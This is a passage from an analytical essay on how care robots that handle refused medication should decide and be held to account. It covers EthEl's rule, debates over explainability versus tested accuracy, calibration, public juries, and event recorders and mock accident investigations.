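The scores for autonomy matter most. If the refusal were fully autonomous, waiting would score +2 and the difference would be −3. No line would then favour calling, so the robot would stay silent however much harm followed. The doctor does not enter how autonomous a refusal is, so the example rests on the assumption that the robot treats every refusal as less than fully autonomous. In Scientific American, the Andersons assume a competent adult patient but state the rule without the condition about full autonomy.

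A newer rule for medication reminders, trained by 2014, uses autonomy scores that run only from −1 to +1. Under this rule, any harm of level 1 leads to a call. A patient who refused an antibiotic for religious reasons would get a visit from a nurse, although under the 2006 rule a professional should accept that refusal as final. The change may be defensible, because a visit is milder than another attempt at persuasion, but a hospital should know which rule its robot follows.

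Because the rule is short, people can also check it for contradictions. Suppose a call at night would prevent some harm, but the sight of a nurse at the bedside would greatly distress the patient. Calling scores +1, −2, −1 and waiting scores −1, +2, +1. Calling is then better than waiting by line 3, but worse by line 4. In the 18 cases that the team considered, harm and benefit never favor different actions, so those cases gave the program no basis for ruling out this contradiction. A new training case could repair the rule before anyone used it on a ward.

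### Who supplies the scores and the right answers

Someone has to enter five numbers into EthEl for each medicine, or 40 for a patient on eight medicines. Each estimate of harm combines how bad the outcome would be with how likely it is. Two doctors' entries could easily differ by an hour or a whole level. The rule uses these estimates to set a precise time for the call, but that doesn't make the estimates more accurate. A readable system does, however, let the nurse look up an estimate and ask the doctor about it.

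The rule also depends on whoever supplies the right answers for training. Hooker and Kim objected in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* (2018) that people's moral intuitions shift with irrelevant circumstances and that professional ethicists seem no more reliable than anyone else. Their evidence for the second claim is indirect, because it compares ethicists' beliefs with their behaviour rather than testing their intuitions.

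The Andersons hold that a machine should not decide by itself in cases where ethicists disagree. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018), who ran the approach in a simulated and a real eldercare robot, expect a fair amount of agreement, because people agree more readily on how machines should treat them than on how to treat one another. Hooker and Kim reply that not choosing is itself a choice. A robot at the bedside either calls a nurse or doesn't. They are right, but a hospital can decide beforehand what the robot does in disputed cases, for example by having it call a nurse at once.

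Hooker and Kim also deny that telling a supervisor about a refusal violates the patient's autonomy. On their account, people exercise autonomy through plans of the form "if these reasons apply, I will do this", and others violate it by interfering with those plans. A patient may prefer that the nurse not know, but the call does not stop her from doing anything. The call could interfere if it had consequences, for instance if patients who missed a dose had to stay indoors and she planned to go to the garden. Informed consent would remove this problem, because if she knew about the policy when she agreed to it, and had a real alternative, she could not rationally plan to go out after refusing the tablet.

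The two approaches disagree about what the robot should do when a patient refuses a medicine that would make them slightly more comfortable. Under the Andersons' rule, the robot does not report the refusal. Hooker and Kim's principles favour telling the supervisor, if the patient has consented, because this does some good and violates no principle. Since both sides have written out their reasoning, a hospital can see that they disagree about whether telling the supervisor deserves the −1 for autonomy, but it still has to decide which side is right.

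Hooker and Kim also make a less convincing criticism. They imagine a company that gives false evidence against an innocent manager for the benefit of ten thousand others, and argue that the Andersons would have to score the violation of her autonomy at −10,001 to forbid this. That would follow if the system added up its scores, but under line 1 a large enough difference in autonomy decides the outcome whatever the other scores are. The example does reveal a gap, because the rule covers only one patient at a time. Anderson and colleagues left justice, the fourth standard principle of medical ethics, for later work, so the rule does not account for the other patients who need the nurse at 18:00.

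Misselhorn (2019), in *A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot*, thinks the values should come from patients, relatives and caregivers instead of ethicists. She considers three duties too few because they leave out privacy and dignity and do not separate physical health from mental well-being. She also objects to using the same rule for everyone, since one patient may welcome frequent checks that would annoy another. Her proposed system would ask each user to choose between options in imagined situations and then adapt to the answers.

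Separate settings for each patient would suit patients better, but would make the robots harder for staff to understand. A nurse who deals with thirty robots would have to look up each patient's settings instead of learning one rule. Misselhorn (2024), in *Machine Ethics in Care*, still wants the moral basis of the decisions to be transparent, and doubts that systems which learn everything from examples are suitable for care, because their behaviour is hard to predict or explain.

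A care robot could also learn readable rules from a human teacher's answers. In *Care Robots Learning Rules of Ethical Behavior* (Dyoub, Costantini and Letteri, 2022), an imaginary robot called Hal asks a teacher about each new kind of situation it meets. A resident, Carla, wants Hal to fetch her some insulin that belongs to another resident, Dave. From six labelled observations, inductive logic programming produces the rule that taking insulin from someone is unethical unless Hal knows that the person is not diabetic. The rule is cautious because it treats missing information as a reason not to act, but a reader can see that it does not check whether Dave agrees or whether insulin is safe for Carla. Dyoub and colleagues call the shortage of training examples one of their main challenges, and these missing checks show how a rule learned from few examples can leave out important conditions.

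Even a rule with the right values can't correct a robot's mistake about what happened. If the robot mistakes a pocketed tablet for a swallowed one, EthEl has no refusal to report, so nobody comes to help. An investigator could read the whole rule without finding the error. This is partly why Anderson and colleagues began with a program that advises people, who could supply the facts themselves.

### Letting a language model talk while a fixed procedure decides

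Rules like EthEl's need inputs in a fixed form, and patients don't talk that way. A patient who says "I'll have it with my tea" has neither clearly refused nor clearly agreed. Designers can try to handle this by using a large language model for the conversation and a fixed procedure for the decision. How much this protects the patient depends on which steps the language model handles.

*Medication counseling with large language models* (Sabel, Wingren and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that combines the two. The prototype is part of a Finnish project on social robots in pharmacies and advises customers about emergency contraceptive pills. The first version could only move between conversational states that its designers had defined, and the team found it too rigid to be useful.

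The new version has two main fixed parts. One is a written specification of the conversation, which gives each step a goal, a risk level from 1 to 5, a test for success and a next step. The other is a knowledge base that lists which allergies, diseases and medicines rule out which pills. The system also uses three language model agents. The first talks to the customer, the second translates her answers into the knowledge base's terms, and the third uses those terms to look up which pills are safe for her. The first agent then tells her the result.

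Suppose the customer mentions coeliac disease. The knowledge base has no entry under that name, but it does have one for "severe malabsorption disorder". A further call to a language model has to classify the first as a type of the second before the lookup can find the pills she should avoid. If the model fails to do this, the lookup may miss those pills even though it is working correctly.

The language models also decide when to use the lookup tools and when to ask another question. In an earlier version, if a term such as "starch" matched several entries, the agent might take the first. The team added a tool that finds similar words, which the third agent can use to check the second agent's work against a stricter threshold. When a conversation departed from the specification, the models still tended to make errors while sounding certain, and could skip a step.

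The fixed procedure therefore only partly determines which pills the customer hears about. Sabel and colleagues give no test results and advise having a person supervise the system at first. A pharmacist could, for example, check a summary of the conversation when the customer pays.

Designers can also place firm limits on what a talking robot may do. Berlinger et al. (2026) describe ElliQ, a companion robot that can track its user's medicines and notify a caregiver if the user feels unwell, but cannot access the user's financial data, even when asked. Such a limit is easy to understand, but it does not determine when the robot should contact someone.

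For the refused tablet, a hospital could separate the two jobs more strictly than the Finnish prototype does. The language model would chat with the patient but pass on only one of three labels: "taken", "not taken" or "unclear". An ordinary program would call the nurse at 18:00 unless the label was "taken". The model could not postpone the call, which is useful if it is prone to unsafe choices. It could still pick the wrong label, so the program should accept "taken" only if the cup is empty. Even then, the tablet might be in the patient's pocket.

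## The view that tested performance matters more than reasons

People who value tested performance above reasons want hospitals to choose the robot that makes the fewest harmful mistakes in trials, even if nobody can follow how it decides. Nobody can tell from a robot's rule, for example, how often patients put tablets in their pockets instead of swallowing them, so somebody has to check and count.

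### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London is the best-known defender of this view. Blackman and Veerapen found that writers on both sides of the debate repeatedly refer to his work. London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, while they sometimes harmed patients by acting on convincing explanations. Surgeons used to remove as much tissue as they could from women with breast cancer because they believed this made the cancer less likely to return. Only clinical trials showed that the theory was false.

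As premises and a conclusion, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A medical decision should above all leave the patient better off.
2. Medicine often lacks reliable knowledge of causes, so a plausible explanation is weak evidence that a method works.
3. Careful trials can show that a method works even if nobody knows why.
4. Choosing a less accurate method because people can explain it leads to avoidable harm.
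5. Therefore, where explanation and tested performance conflict, people should choose tested performance, and use the method only for the task on which they tested it.

London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless some other benefit to patients makes up for the lost accuracy.

He answers the asthma case by restricting models to the tasks they were tested for. He thinks a model that predicts a low risk of death for pneumonia patients with asthma is correct when those patients receive their usual care, which includes intensive care. Using the model to decide who needs that care would be a mistake, because nobody had tested it for that purpose. He wants developers to specify what their software is for, as drug makers do, and then compare it with current practice in trials that measure patients' health. But researchers discovered the asthma problem because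 they could read a rule. A trial that sent patients with asthma home might also have exposed the problem, but only by harming some of them.

The second premise fits some of a care robot's work better than the rest. London contrasts medicine with structural engineering, where people understand the causes well enough to justify a design by explaining it. The fault in the Finnish dispensers' alarms was an engineering problem of this kind. The message stopped at the first person on the list, and people could see why that was dangerous without a trial. Predicting which patients will fall ill on a given night is more like prescribing lithium. The fourth premise supports the view only if the explainable method is less accurate, which Rudin disputes for the kind of data a robot would use to decide whether to call.

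### Trust in a reliable process

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) defend opaque medical software using reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer can't describe the process. Most people trust their eyesight on this basis. Durán and Jongsma imagine a program called dose-AI that calculates chemotherapy doses. They argue that if its results are right most of the time, staff are justified in believing that the next dose is right too.

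People who hold this view doubt that an explanation would give staff a better reason to believe the robot. A post hoc explanation usually comes from a second program, so staff need a reason to believe that program too. If it is also opaque, they are no better off. This objection doesn't apply to a rule like EthEl's.

Staff still need evidence that dose-AI is reliable. Durán and Jongsma list four kinds: comparisons with known solutions and experimental data, checks that a result doesn't depend on a quirk of the model, a history of successful and failed uses, and expert judgement. For the robot in the refused-tablet case, a hospital might compare the robot's log with what nurses found in the cup, repeat the test with a television on, ask other hospitals about their experience with the robot, and have a specialist in Parkinson's disease review the waiting times. A system that is reliable at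 one hospital may be less reliable at another. Durán and Jongsma note that Watson for Oncology, a program that advised on cancer treatment, was not equally reliable in New York and Copenhagen.

In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) uses a 2016 study to show that a high test score is not enough by itself. Two computer scientists trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from other people by their faces. It scored 0.954 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its performance fell to chance, so the original result was not just memorisation. Durán still denies that anyone is justified in believing that a person is a criminal because of their face, however well the network sorts photographs. A care robot could have a similar problem if it learned to recognise "confused" patients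 from labels that hurried staff had assigned by appearance. It might match those labels almost every time and still be wrong about which patients are confused.

Knowing that a result is reliable also doesn't settle how to act on it. Suppose a program reliably detects a raised risk of a dangerous infection in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects, and both groups could say that they were putting safety first. Durán and Jongsma therefore want people to decide how to act on the software's results. Their argument can justify a nurse in believing the care robot's estimate that a patient is probably safe until 18:00, but it doesn't justify letting the robot act on that estimate by waiting.

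### The doubt about explaining single cases

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that current methods of explanation are unlikely to provide trust, transparency or protection from bias when clinicians make decisions about individual patients. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, give the example of a medical scan on which an explanation program highlights an area where the doctor recognises a kidney. The doctor has to guess whether the software responded to the kidney or to something else in the same place, so the highlighting can reassure the doctor without good reason. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026), in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, report that researchers have obtained reassuring explanations even for untrained models.

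In a talk reported in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi did recommend explanations for auditing and monitoring systems, where they can help people find flaws and biases.

Cinà and colleagues reply that the problem with single cases depends on the data. A doctor can judge whether a blood glucose entry is a sensible reason for concern because it has a fixed meaning, unlike a bright patch on a scan. The data within a care robot differ in the same way. A nurse can check a reason such as "tablet still in cup", but could do little with a highlighted half-second of a sound recording.

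Hatherley and colleagues point out that human experts' explanations often don't match how they reached their judgements either, yet other people find them useful. The dispute still depends on whether imperfect explanations help clinicians more than they mislead them, and only experiments can answer that.

Cinà and colleagues also call the choice between testing and explanation a false dichotomy, because a hospital can demand both. Explanations can make testing safer. If developers find that a model relies on something medically absurd, they can discard it before a trial exposes patients to it. Demanding both is compatible with London's argument, which gives priority to performance only when a hospital has to choose.

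### What two citizens' juries chose

The first premise is about what patients need, and there is some evidence on what the public wants. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports on two citizens' juries held in February 2019, one in Manchester and one in Coventry. In a citizens' jury, members of the public question expert witnesses and discuss a policy problem before they vote. Each jury lasted five days and had 18 members, chosen to resemble the English population.

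The jurors considered four uses of AI: diagnosing strokes, matching donor kidneys to patients, selecting job applicants, and a criminal justice scenario involving the risk of reoffending. For each use they chose between three systems. System A was less accurate than a human expert but explained its decisions fully. System B was as accurate as an expert and could show which factors mattered, but not how. System C was more accurate than an expert and explained almost nothing.

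| Scenario | Votes for A | Votes for B | Votes for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke diagnosis | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Kidney matching | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In the two health scenarios, jurors thought accuracy would save lives and prevent the waste of kidneys. One group compared being matched with a kidney to winning the lottery, where people care that they won, not how the balls were drawn. In recruitment, jurors doubted that there was a single best candidate, and thought rejected applicants could use an explanation to do better next time. In criminal justice, they worried about biased data and wanted people to be able to challenge a decision.

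Even in healthcare, 13 of the 36 jurors thought it at least fairly important for a patient to receive an explanation in the kidney scenario, and 10 thought so in the stroke scenario. The witnesses may also have influenced the difference between sectors. Those in the health scenarios included a patient waiting for a kidney, while those for recruitment and criminal justice were people who would use the systems rather than be assessed by them.

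*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* reached a similar conclusion by asking people to set a slider between the two qualities for several uses of AI. Its instructions said that more accurate AI is often less explainable. The juries worked from the same assumption, so neither study shows what people would choose if an explainable system performed equally well. Doctors may feel differently from the public. Van der Veer and colleagues cite a survey of 170 physicians in which 88 per cent preferred explainable AI, although it didn't ask them to give up accuracy for it.

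The case of the refused tablet concerns health, but it shares features that made the jurors want explanations in the other two scenarios. The patient can act on an explanation by taking the tablet after all, and she may want to dispute the record if the robot misheard her. A stroke patient in an ambulance can't act on an explanation or dispute a record. The votes therefore support an accurate but opaque predictor of sudden illness more clearly than an opaque response to a refusal.

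### How far the comparison with drugs holds

London's argument relies on a comparison with drugs. Stier (2026), in *Lost in digitalization*, rejects this comparison because a drug's mechanism stays the same. A drug may affect two patients differently, but only because the patients differ. Some software is "locked", meaning it stops learning before anyone uses it on patients. Adaptive software keeps learning from new data, so the program in use may differ from the one tested in a trial. Stier adds that even locked software may become less predictable if it can search new sources of data.

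A care robot's performance can change even if the robot doesn't learn. An update to its speech recognition might make it better at understanding most patients but worse at understanding those with a strong accent. The robot might move to a ward with louder televisions. Nurses who have answered many needless calls may also start to ignore it, so the same alert at 18:00 brings help later than it did in the trial. One critic whom Blackman and Veerapen quote similarly argues that accurate software doesn't necessarily improve patients' health, because people respond differently to machines than to their own judgement or to colleagues.

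These differences weaken the comparison, but it still holds. An unchanged antibiotic can also become less effective as bacteria grow resistant, and doctors discover this by continuing to test. London likewise wants hospitals to keep auditing software after they introduce it. An explanation of how a robot made one decision wouldn't show that its performance had declined over time. But evidence about a robot may become outdated with its next update, whereas evidence about a drug may last for decades. Since trials are slow and expensive, a hospital that relies on them has a strong reason to insist on locked software and to treat each important update as a new product.

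Blackman and Veerapen think a doctor can check whether a patient resembles the people in the software's training data, just as a doctor can compare a patient with the people in a drug's trials. The doctor doesn't need an explanation of any particular output to do this, but the developer must disclose who was in the training data. Even a hospital that doesn't ask for reasons therefore needs some transparency about how developers built and tested the robot.

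Cinà and colleagues suggest a better comparison with X-ray machines, which only specialists may operate because the operator has to understand what can go wrong. A care robot is closer to an X-ray machine than to a pill in this respect. The nurse doesn't need to know how it recognises speech, but he should know that it often mishears patients when a television is on, and testing is a good way to find that out.

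### Whether this particular alert is wrong

A nurse who receives an alert wants to know whether that alert is correct, and he can't learn this from the robot's average accuracy, even if it is high. Suppose 93 of a robot's last 100 alerts were justified. Ninety concerned patients who speak clearly, and 88 of those were justified. The other ten concerned patients with slurred speech, and only five of those were justified. A nurse who relies on the average will be far too confident in an alert about a patient with slurred speech.

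Stier's more general objection is that experience can show that a system has succeeded for a population, but can't show in the same way that it will succeed for a patient it has never dealt with. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, accept a version of this, even though Durán is a leading defender of reliabilism. They discuss teams in which a person and an AI together make fewer errors than either would alone. People can measure this advantage only once they know the right answers, so they can't use the measurement to choose whom to rely on when making the decision. They treat past success as one piece of evidence that the team is reliable, to be weighed with others.

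Defenders of tested performance can reply that the robot should report how uncertain it is in each case and refer doubtful cases to a person. This requires calibration, which means that the robot's stated probabilities match how often things happen. When a calibrated robot reports an 80 per cent chance that the patient took the tablet, the patient will have taken it about 80 times in 100.

The table shows an invented robot that offers 1,000 tablets and is perfectly calibrated.

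| Robot's estimate that the patient took the tablet | Offers | Taken | Not taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 800 | 792 | 8 |
| 80% | 150 | 120 | 30 |
| 40% | 50 | 20 | 30 |

If the robot assumes that every tablet with an estimate above 50 per cent was taken, it sends a nurse to the 50 patients in the last row and overlooks 38 missed doses. If it refers every case below 95 per cent, nurses make 200 visits and find 60 of the 68 missed doses, but 140 of those visits are to patients who had taken their tablets.

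The right threshold depends on the medicine. If a missed dose is 20 times as bad as a needless visit, a visit is worthwhile whenever the robot's estimate is below 20/21, or about 95 per cent. The threshold would be much lower for a vitamin tablet. The nurse doesn't need to know how the robot arrived at these estimates, so the hospital can use them even if the predictor is completely opaque.

The hospital has to check that the estimates are right. If patients had missed 40 of the 800 doses in the first row, the robot would still report 99 per cent for each, and no nurse would visit. But one confident mistake doesn't prove that a robot is badly calibrated. The heart-attack model gave 97 per cent confidence to a wrong answer about one patient, and a well-calibrated model would be wrong in about three of every hundred such cases.

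Calibration is also an average, so the original objection still applies on a smaller scale. The 150 patients in the second row might include 30 with slurred speech, of whom only 15 took their tablets, and 120 others, of whom 105 did. The estimate of 80 per cent is correct for the whole row but too high for the first group and too low for the second. The hospital can check calibration separately for patients with slurred speech, but the more finely it divides its patients, the fewer cases it has in each group.

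An estimate also doesn't show the nurse what to check. From "80 per cent", he learns only that a visit may be worthwhile. If the robot reported "cup empty, but no swallow detected", he would know to ask whether the patient had put the medicine in a pocket.

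## The view that records and investigation matter most

Even a robot that estimates its own uncertainty well will sometimes leave a patient without help. People who put records and investigation first want a hospital to prepare for that before it switches the robot on. They consider it essential, after harm, to have a trustworthy record of what the robot sensed and did, and a body able to investigate. They treat the robot's own explanation as one piece of evidence at best. Webb, Jirotka and colleagues write in *Human-robot relationships and the development of responsible social robots* that investigators should not take this explanation at face value, and that a recorder improves safety only as part of an inquiry that also hears witnesses and experts.

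*Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) supports this view with a fictional accident. An elderly woman called Rose has a robot that fetches drinks, reminds her to take her medicine and should call for help if she falls. One afternoon a neighbour finds her collapsed on the floor. The robot is moving around the flat, apparently aimlessly, and has not raised an alarm. Rose recovers, and her family want to know whether the robot caused the fall and why it didn't call for help. They depend entirely on the manufacturer's goodwill to find out, and the manufacturer may not have the data to answer them.

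### What an event recorder stores

An event recorder is a data logger that stores a robot's inputs, internal states and actions for investigators. The roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed in 2017 that every robot have one. They called it an ethical black box because they think it would be unethical not to have one. They modelled it on the flight data recorder, which stores more than 1,000 kinds of measurement on a modern aircraft.

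*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a draft open standard for a robot's data recorder. The robot's control software sends data to the recorder and receives nothing back, so the recorder can't affect what the robot does. One record identifies the robot, its maker and a responsible person to contact. Another gives the number of records in the store and the dates of the oldest and newest. The rest describe the robot's operation and can include motor positions, sensor readings, battery level, Wi-Fi connection, sound clips, camera pictures, the words the robot heard and spoke, and a numbered code for each decision. The maker can add a reason after each code but doesn't have to.

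The draft suggests recording movements and short-range sensor readings every two seconds, and pictures every ten seconds. The recorder stores irregular events, such as a user's command, when they happen. Every record has the date and the time to the millisecond, plus a separate field for the robot's own clock in case the two disagree. Clock errors matter when investigators compare the robot's log with a hospital's other systems. In the draft's example, one command is timestamped about eleven seconds earlier than the record before it. This is presumably a typing error, but in a real log an investigator would have to find out whether the order or the clock was wrong.

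Once a recorder's storage is full, new records overwrite the oldest. A flight recorder typically keeps 17 to 25 hours of data, and a car's recorder may keep only 30 seconds. A ward robot could keep much more. If it took one picture every ten seconds, it would take 8,640 a day, which would fill about 2.7 gigabytes at the file size in the draft's example. A 32-gigabyte card would therefore hold about twelve days of pictures. If an investigator arrived after three weeks, the robot would already have overwritten the records from the evening in question, unless somebody had copied them.

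Each record ends with a checksum, a short code that the recorder calculates from the contents. If a fault garbles the record, the code no longer matches. The checksum gives little protection against tampering, because the draft specifies a non-cryptographic one, and a person who edits a record can calculate a new code.

Researchers in Munich proposed stronger protection for the records of GARMI, a humanoid robot for nursing care. According to bidt, the Bavarian institute that supported the project, their recorder would encrypt, hash and sign the records. Encryption makes a record unreadable without a key. A cryptographic hash is a code that changes if anyone alters the record, and a digital signature shows whose secret key was used to sign it. Whoever holds the signing key could still alter a record and sign it again, so someone else should keep a copy of the original signature.

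*Data Recording for Responsible Robotics* (Skerlj, Braun and colleagues, 2023) describes a recorder for the robot GARMI, based on interviews, fieldwork, and ethical and legal analysis. The recorder must collect only necessary data, protect sensitive data, represent the robot's behaviour accurately, and display the data to users. The team included the last requirement so that people without technical training could take part in holding someone to account. For example, the recorder can replay a rehabilitation session in a virtual and anonymised form. In *More transparency in the human-robot interaction*, a press release from the Technical University of Munich, Maximilian Braun explains that the team records all interactions to understand exactly what happened in an accident. This is hard to reconcile with collecting only necessary data, unless every interaction counts as necessary.

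Winfield's draft standard does not settle who may read the records. A hospital could let nurses see the robot's decisions on their own ward, let patients see their own records, and let only investigators access sound and pictures.

### A log of the refused tablet

The table shows an invented, much shortened log of the refused-tablet case. At the suggested rates, the full log for those two hours would contain 3,600 routine records and 720 pictures.

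| Time | Type of record | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 16:00:04 | Robot's speech | "Here is your four o'clock tablet." |
| 16:00:09 | Microphone | Four-second sound clip |
| 16:00:13 | Words recognised | "no not now" |
| 16:00:13 | Decision and reason | 0012, wait: "refused, 120-minute timer started" |
| 16:00:20 | Camera | Picture of tablet in cup |
| 17:21:40 | Microphone | Three-second sound clip |
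| 17:21:43 | Words recognised | "I feel sleepy" |
| 17:21:43 | Decision and reason | 0012, wait: "no alarm word" |
| 18:00:10 | Camera | Picture of tablet in cup |
| 18:00:13 | Decision and reason | 0031, call nurse: "timer ended, tablet in cup" |
| 18:00:14 | Wi-Fi | Connected, strong signal |
| 18:00:14 | Message | Call sent to nurse's phone |

The patient asked why a nurse was coming now. Staff can answer her from the decision logged at 18:00:13, which was made because two hours had passed and the tablet was still in the cup.

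The nurse wants to know why the call came so late, and the robot's log gives only part of the answer. It shows that the robot waited for a 120-minute timer and sent its message a second after deciding to call. Neither the log nor the rule shows who chose 120 minutes, or why. If a server held up the message after the robot sent it, the nurse would need the server's log to find out.

The investigator, who asked what the robot sensed between four and six, gains the most. In the clip from 17:21, the patient says "I feel shaky", but the software recognised "shaky" as "sleepy". The investigator could not have found this error from the recognised words alone. Winfield and colleagues would ideally store both the raw sound and the text. The record still lacks anything that happened silently and out of the camera's view.

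The hospital still does not know how often its robots get this wrong. With logs from all thirty robots, it could count refusals, calls and delays, but it could not tell from the logs alone which delays were mistakes.

### Three questions, and why aviation leaves out blame

Accident investigators ask what happened, why it happened, and how to prevent it from happening again. Winfield and colleagues work through all three questions for Rose.

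The fictional investigators interview Rose, the neighbour, a paramedic and a cleaner, and read the last 24 hours of the robot's log. Rose had slipped while reaching for a high cupboard from a chair, and had forgotten to put on her fall-alarm bracelet. The robot had repeatedly lost its connection to the hub that links the devices in her home, and its camera and navigation sensors were producing errors. It had asked aloud for help with the connection, but Rose had probably not understood the problem.

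To find out why, the team uses why-because analysis. Investigators draw a graph of causes and test each link by asking whether the later event would have happened without the earlier one. The cleaner had been wiping the robot with disinfectant, as the retirement complex required, and this had almost certainly damaged its sensors. The robot had not caused the fall, but every way it had of raising the alarm depended on its connection to the hub. Without that connection, it received no data from the sensors in the flat, and it was too far away to hear Rose call. Even the bracelet would have failed, because its signal also went through the hub.

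The team therefore recommends a backup mobile connection first. It also wants the robot to report a lost connection to a maintenance engineer instead of to Rose, and the cleaner to stop using disinfectant on the robot. If the complex had only reprimanded the cleaner, the next resident to fall would have had the same unreliable alarm. Winfield and colleagues invented the accident and could make sure every clue was available, so the example explains the method but doesn't show how often it succeeds.

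The aviation industry keeps this kind of inquiry separate from efforts to assign blame or liability. Investigators of major air accidents may use what they collect only to improve safety, and nobody may use it to punish individuals or pursue legal claims. Many airlines also keep their safety teams separate from line management. This separation is meant to get people to speak openly. Rose's cleaner might not have mentioned the disinfectant if she had feared for her job.

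*AUDITA* (2026), which proposes a successor to the ethical black box for groups of autonomous systems, would instead use one certified record both for blame-free learning and for deciding who was responsible and to what extent. The two approaches may be compatible, because the case for separating learning from blame concerns people's statements more than sensor readings. A hospital could give a court the robot's log and keep staff interviews confidential. But the log may show when the nurse arrived, and nurses who expect managers to read it might avoid the robot or switch it off. The log could also protect nurses from unfair blame. Winfield and colleagues cite research on "moral crumple zones", where human operators take the blame for failures they did not fully control.

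Investigations also need qualified investigators. In 2020, Winfield and colleagues found no equivalent of Britain's air accident investigators for social robots, and doubted that the regulators of care homes and workplaces had the expertise to do the job. They proposed a team of five: an independent lead investigator, two independent experts (one on human-robot interaction, one on robot hardware and software), a manager from the place where the accident happened, and a senior engineer from the manufacturer. A hospital would not need all five for every minor incident, such as a late call. Airlines and hospitals already investigate most minor incidents themselves, often within days or weeks.

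### The mock investigations

RoboTIPS, a five-year British research project, tested these ideas by staging accidents. *Role-Play as Responsible Robotics* (Webb, Dumitru and colleagues, 2021) describes 22 online interviews held in November 2020 about a version of Rose's fall. Each participant played a 70-year-old neighbour, looked at drawings of the scene and decided what to do. In the story, they all heard the robot ask for help because it could not connect to the internet. The interviewer then asked what they had seen, as if the manager of the complex were questioning them the next day.

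After only a few minutes, several participants did not recall the robot speaking or moving closer, even when the interviewer prompted them. Some may not have been concentrating, since they were at home looking at drawings. A witness to a real accident would have more reason to pay attention, but would also be more distressed and might have to wait days for an interview.

Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024), in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, describe a staged accident involving a real powered frame that supports the wearer's arms. Its makers designed it for rehabilitation, but the scenario is set in a warehouse. In February 2024, one volunteer wore the frame and played Paul, a worker who lifts boxes, while another played Mike, his supervisor. Others played a second supervisor, a senior manager, a paramedic and the manufacturer's representative.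 Only the volunteer playing Paul knew the whole plot. Two investigators arrived afterwards, knowing only what type of robot was involved.

In the story, Paul and Mike quarrel, and Mike falls and hurts his back. Paul then goes back to work alone, against his manager's advice. A box falls on his face, and the second supervisor finds him unconscious. The witnesses disagree about both events. Mike accuses Paul of pushing him with the exoskeleton's extra strength, which Paul denies. Paul blames his own accident on the exoskeleton, which he says stopped responding and kept him from shielding his face. The manager thinks Paul was upset and made a wrong movement.

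The exoskeleton's recorder was designed to store twelve values every second, covering muscle signals, the resulting commands to the motors, and the position, torque and temperature of each elbow. At the time of Paul's accident, every value fell to zero. The investigators correctly concluded, with high confidence, that the power had failed, which supported Paul's account over the manager's. The organisers had cut it deliberately. The investigators were less sure whether Paul had pushed Mike during the quarrel. The log showed no arm movement at that moment, so he might not have, but an unplanned fault had left the muscle signals out of the log.

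They recommended a minimum distance between the wearer and co-workers, and a rule that workers must stop when told. They also wanted a fail-safe to prevent the arms from freezing under load if the power fails, and an alarm for failed muscle sensors.

Winfield and colleagues call the zeros in the log unambiguous evidence of a power failure, but they also report that a log full of zeros could mean the recorder had failed. They suggest adding a "heartbeat", a regular record that the robot is on and working. The investigators had trouble understanding the data and wanted a tool to plot or replay it. Robot engineers want similar tools for their own work. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026), for example, describes a slider for moving through a recorded run and a 3D reconstruction of the robot's posture. The investigators also thought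 they should have read the log before the interviews so they could ask better questions, but they warned that a log can mislead because it is persuasive and covers only part of what happened.

The exercise is encouraging but limited. No second team investigated the same accident without the recorder, and the lead investigator, Carl Macrae, had helped write the 2020 framework. A loss of power is also much easier to recognise in a log than a mistaken judgement about a patient.

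### What IEEE 7001 requires for each audience

Winfield also chaired the group that wrote IEEE 7001, a standard for the transparency of autonomous systems. The engineering association IEEE (2022) approved it in December 2021 and published it in March 2022. The standard is still active, and IEEE lists no current project to revise it.

The standard grades transparency from 0 to 5 for each of five audiences. The table summarises the draft that Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) described in *IEEE P7001* before the standard was approved.

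| Audience | Examples of lower levels | Examples of higher levels |
|---|---|---|
| Users | A manual or an interactive simulation | Answers to "why did you just do that?" and "what would you do if...?" |
| Public and bystanders | The robot identifies itself as a machine | Warnings and information about the data it collects |
| Safety certifiers | Evidence of how the maker tested the system | Access to source code and everything needed to repeat the tests |
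| Accident investigators | A recording of the robot's surroundings | A log of decisions with reasons, and tools for viewing it |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | Certified quality management | Ethical governance and complete audit trails |

Because the invented log includes the reasons for decisions, it would reach level 4 for investigators if its format followed an open or industry standard. Level 5 would also require viewing tools like those the exoskeleton investigators wanted. One of the draft's example questions for users is what the robot would do if the user forgot to take their medicine. A patient who could ask this before 16:00 would know about the two-hour timer before she refused.

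A system complies with the standard if it reaches level 1 for just one audience. A care robot with a manual but no log could therefore comply, so a hospital should ask which level the robot reaches for each audience. Winfield and colleagues want the choice of level to depend on the risk. They think level 3 is enough for investigators of a fictional hospital vacuum cleaner, which has few behaviours and stores no personal data. A robot that responds to refusals makes riskier decisions and almost certainly has to record personal data.

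### Privacy, control and missing reasons

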